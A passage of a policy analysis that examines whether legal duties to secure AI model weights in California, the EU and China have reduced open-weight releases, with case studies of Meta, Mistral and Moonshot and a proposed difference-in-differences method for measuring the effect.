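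On 10 August 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* gives its size as 30 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. At that rate, Meta would have needed more than 550 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53, which is implausible. The law's security duty therefore almost certainly didn't cover Glimmer's weights, and their publication is little evidence of how the duty affects larger models.

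The more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 would be a better test of whether security duties deter publication. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported on the day of the Glimmer launch that Meta had promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2's weights within a few weeks. The promise is evidence that Meta's lawyers did not consider the duties an obvious barrier, but a release would be stronger evidence.

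Zuckerberg also published an essay of about 6,500 words complaining that American law puts open models at a disadvantage. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) quotes him on the "many additional restrictions on training data" that American laboratories face, a "friction" he wanted the government to reduce. The restrictions that The Straits Times and Mint report are about data, although the essay would have been a natural place to complain about weight security if it had been a serious obstacle to publishing.

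He also said Meta would give its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. If the directors later block an open release, those criteria will be the first explanation to consider.

### Mistral keeps publishing but changes its licence

Mistral is a useful case because it is based in the EU and signed the Code of Practice in 2025. It has published several models since the EU duties began. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* announced the release of Large 3, then the company's most capable model, under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence. The company said it aimed to support developers and put AI "in people's hands". In March 2026, its *Introducing Mistral Small 4* described another Apache release as continuing the company's commitment to open AI.

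Mistral offered a preview of Large 4 through its API on 6 October and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. It published them on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, 23 days after customers could first use the model.

It is unclear whether Mistral had a legal duty to secure the weights during those 23 days, because Mistral doesn't state in its documents whether Large 4 counts as a model with systemic risk. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only 52 billion of them at each step. By the same rule of thumb, it would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 32 trillion tokens of training, which a large developer could well have used. The release is evidence about the duty's effect only if the duty applied, in which case the duty didn't stop the release or delay it for long.

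Mistral has become less open in one respect. Large 4 comes under a modified licence that lets companies use and retrain the model, but anyone offering it to others as a service needs a commercial licence from Mistral. This protects Mistral's hosting business from competitors. Security duties don't explain this change, because the restriction doesn't keep the weights secret.

Publishing weights also helps Mistral sell its models. heise's *Mistral AI* reports that the company aims its Medium 3.5 model, whose weights are public too, mainly at customers who want European control of their data, low prices and the option of running the model themselves. Security costs would have to be high to make a developer close its models if its customers are paying partly for openness.

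Safety does affect what Mistral releases. The company admits that Large 4 could make real cyberattacks easier, and says it adjusted the safeguards because of this. It offers a specialised cybersecurity version only to selected partners, such as Orange Cyberdefense. Mistral reports that the public version refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but this figure applies only to the unmodified model.

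### Moonshot weakens a model so that it can publish it

Moonshot, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published the weights. California's security duty probably didn't apply. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached California's threshold of 10^26 training operations. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25. That is twice the EU's threshold, so the AI Act could cover the leading Chinese models if their developers place them on the European market.

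Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gives several reasons why Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Open release attracts investors and staff, as DeepSeek's success showed. The companies also have too few advanced chips to serve all their users while training new models, and publication lets others run the models on their own hardware. A duty that ends on release does not weaken these motives.

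Moonshot explained its thinking more specifically in October, when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and exercises because it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The released version still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

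Moonshot deliberately made K3.1 Pro less capable than it could have been. This was a safety judgment about publication, and Moonshot would have had the same reason to make it without any duty to prevent theft. A count of published models can miss this important effect, because K3.1 Pro would still count as one more open-weight model.

Chinese law might have contributed. The announcement came about a week after China proposed export controls on certain AI hacking tools. A week is too short to rebuild a training programme, but the commerce ministry said it had consulted leading companies beforehand, so Moonshot may have known about the proposal earlier. Moonshot planned to publish the K3.1 Pro weights by 4 November.

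### Other reasons to keep weights private

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were selling access to closed models before any of these duties existed, so their continued secrecy needs no new explanation.

A more recent reason for publishing less is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. A provider can try to block this while it hosts the model, but it can't once rivals can run the model on their own machines. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* lists fear of distillation among the reasons the leading American laboratories don't publish even their older models.

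Developers have some reason to fear that competitors will copy their models. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation, and it attributed the campaigns to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that better defences against distillation have helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. This suggests that keeping a model behind an API gives its owner some protection.

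Chip restrictions also make the effect of security laws harder to measure. The same article describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. If Chinese developers publish fewer large models in 2027, the shortage of computing power will be a more likely cause than any duty to guard weights.

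### What companies and researchers asked for in 2026

In an open letter that Microsoft published in July 2026, signatories including Google and Nvidia urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They accepted that open models have "real and distinct risks", CBS News reported. Their position is compatible with a law that requires developers to guard unreleased weights. A company can also support the right to publish while keeping its own best models closed, as Google does.

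Anthropic did not sign. Amodei's reply disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and he thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. He and the signatories disagree about what happens after publication, and neither argument depends on how well a developer protects the weights beforehand.

The leading AI laboratories want an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let competitors cooperate against theft and distillation without being accused of collusion. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, proposes that laboratories using this protection should in return have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations.

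A fixed schedule could put pressure on the evaluators to pass a model on time. The requirement to pass an independent evaluation first is a sensible answer, provided the laboratory can miss a date without losing its legal protection. Finding models to release is a harder problem, because they would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to reveal valuable techniques. The institute believes that such models exist but accepts that the range may be narrow. As Chinese models improve, a competitive model will also be more dangerous, and the range could disappear.

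The institute attributes the shortage of American open models to developers' commercial choices and fear of distillation. It therefore offers laboratories something they want in exchange for publishing, and doesn't ask for weaker security duties.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators sort models into three tiers and ban anyone from publishing the weights of those in the top tier, which would contain the most capable systems. If legislators adopted this, the release rule would reduce publication, as intended, and it would be a mistake to attribute the decline to security duties.

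### China's draft controls on model weights

Chinese authorities are tightening control over domestic AI technology, and their plans would affect open releases. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that in July 2026 officials talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about new export limits and heavier penalties for the theft of AI technology. Penalties for theft would not affect a company that chooses to publish, but officials were also considering stricter reviews before release, which could delay a model containing sensitive technology and limit foreigners' access to it, according to The Standard's *China tightens DeepSeek and other AI models*. A company can't exclude foreigners from a file that anyone can download, so limiting their access to an open-weight model would amount to banning its open release.

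The draft that followed on 16 October was much more favourable to publication. It would require a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of any model that used at least 10^26 training operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models of the size covered.

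China's draft changes to its list of prohibited and restricted technology exports exempt technology that is already public. A company that wants to publish a restricted model for the first time could get an automatic licence. In a statement reprinted by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the commerce ministry said exporters could in effect go ahead as soon as they had filed (*商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026).

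Under the Chinese draft, a company that installed a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would need a licence, and the automatic procedure might not be available. If it instead published the same weights for everyone, including that customer, approval would be close to automatic. The draft makes more sense as a way to keep track of technology and protect trade secrets than as a way to keep dangerous models out of foreign hands.

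Models with hacking abilities may be an exception. The draft would prohibit the export of some technologies for generating malicious code, and the automatic licence applies only to technologies that are restricted rather than prohibited. Publishing a new model could therefore be illegal if officials placed it in the prohibited category, although the exemption would cover it if its weights were already public. This gives developers a reason to remove hacking abilities before publication, as Moonshot did, or to publish before the rule becomes final. ChinaTalk argues that developers of models above the size threshold have a similar incentive to hurry.

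Until the final version takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed open releases within a week of the announcement, according to a state media account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This is some evidence that registration doesn't prevent publication, though the account comes from a government with an interest in showing that the system works. Inc. Russia reported that it was unclear whether registration would apply to the K3.1 Pro weights.

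The rules were still a draft on 20 November, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Akin. Webster's view from August, that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't settled the balance, still seems right. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests could change officials' minds. He considers fear of political dissidents a less likely reason for a ban, because the government already monitors online life closely.

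### How to isolate the effect

A proper test would compare developers that a duty covers with developers it doesn't, before and after the duty began (a difference-in-differences comparison). The change among uncovered developers is an estimate of what would have happened without the duty. Subtracting it from the change among covered developers gives the duty's estimated effect.

Suppose that covered developers published the weights of 6 out of 20 new models (30%) before the law and 4 out of 20 (20%) afterwards, while uncovered developers published 10 out of 20 (50%) before and 9 out of 20 (45%) afterwards. The share fell by 10 percentage points for covered developers and by 5 for uncovered developers, so the estimated effect of the law is a reduction of 5 percentage points.

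With so few models, that estimate would have a margin of error of about 41 points in each direction, even if each release were an independent decision. To distinguish an effect of 5 points from chance, a researcher would need nearly 1,400 models in each of the four groups. Only a few companies train models above the legal thresholds, so this count could detect a very large drop in open releases but not a modest one.

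The number of days between a model's first public use and the publication of its weights would be a more sensitive measure. It was 23 days for Mistral Large 4 and 14 for Z.AI's GLM-5.3. A security duty that made publication harder might lengthen this delay without stopping any release. Researchers would also have to count models whose weights were never published, because the strongest effect a duty could have is to prevent publication.

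The comparison also needs similar developers. Those below California's revenue threshold have less income to protect and are probably more willing to publish for that reason alone. Chinese developers mostly fall outside SB 53, but they face their own export rules and a shortage of chips. Comparing large and small models from the same company, such as Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer, removes differences between companies. But large models are usually more profitable and more dangerous, so the researcher would have to check whether the gap in publication rates between large and small models widened after the law took effect.

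The EU's security rules took effect in August 2025 together with its risk assessment rules, and California's took effect in January 2026 together with its public reporting rules. Even a perfect comparison of publication before and after either date therefore could not separate the effect of the security rules from that of the others.

The EU's exemption for models weaker than the best published one lifts only Commitment 6, so it could help separate the effect of the security commitment from that of the others. After a strong new open model appears, a researcher could record how often signatories publish their newly exempt closed models in the following months. The new competitor also reduces what older models can earn, which might lead companies to publish them anyway. To account for this, the researcher could compare signatories with companies that haven't signed, whose closed models face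 the same competition but were never subject to Commitment 6. If the two groups published at different rates after the same release, the security commitment would be a plausible cause. Meta, which hasn't signed and has kept a major model closed, is an obvious candidate for the second group, but one company is far too few for this comparison.
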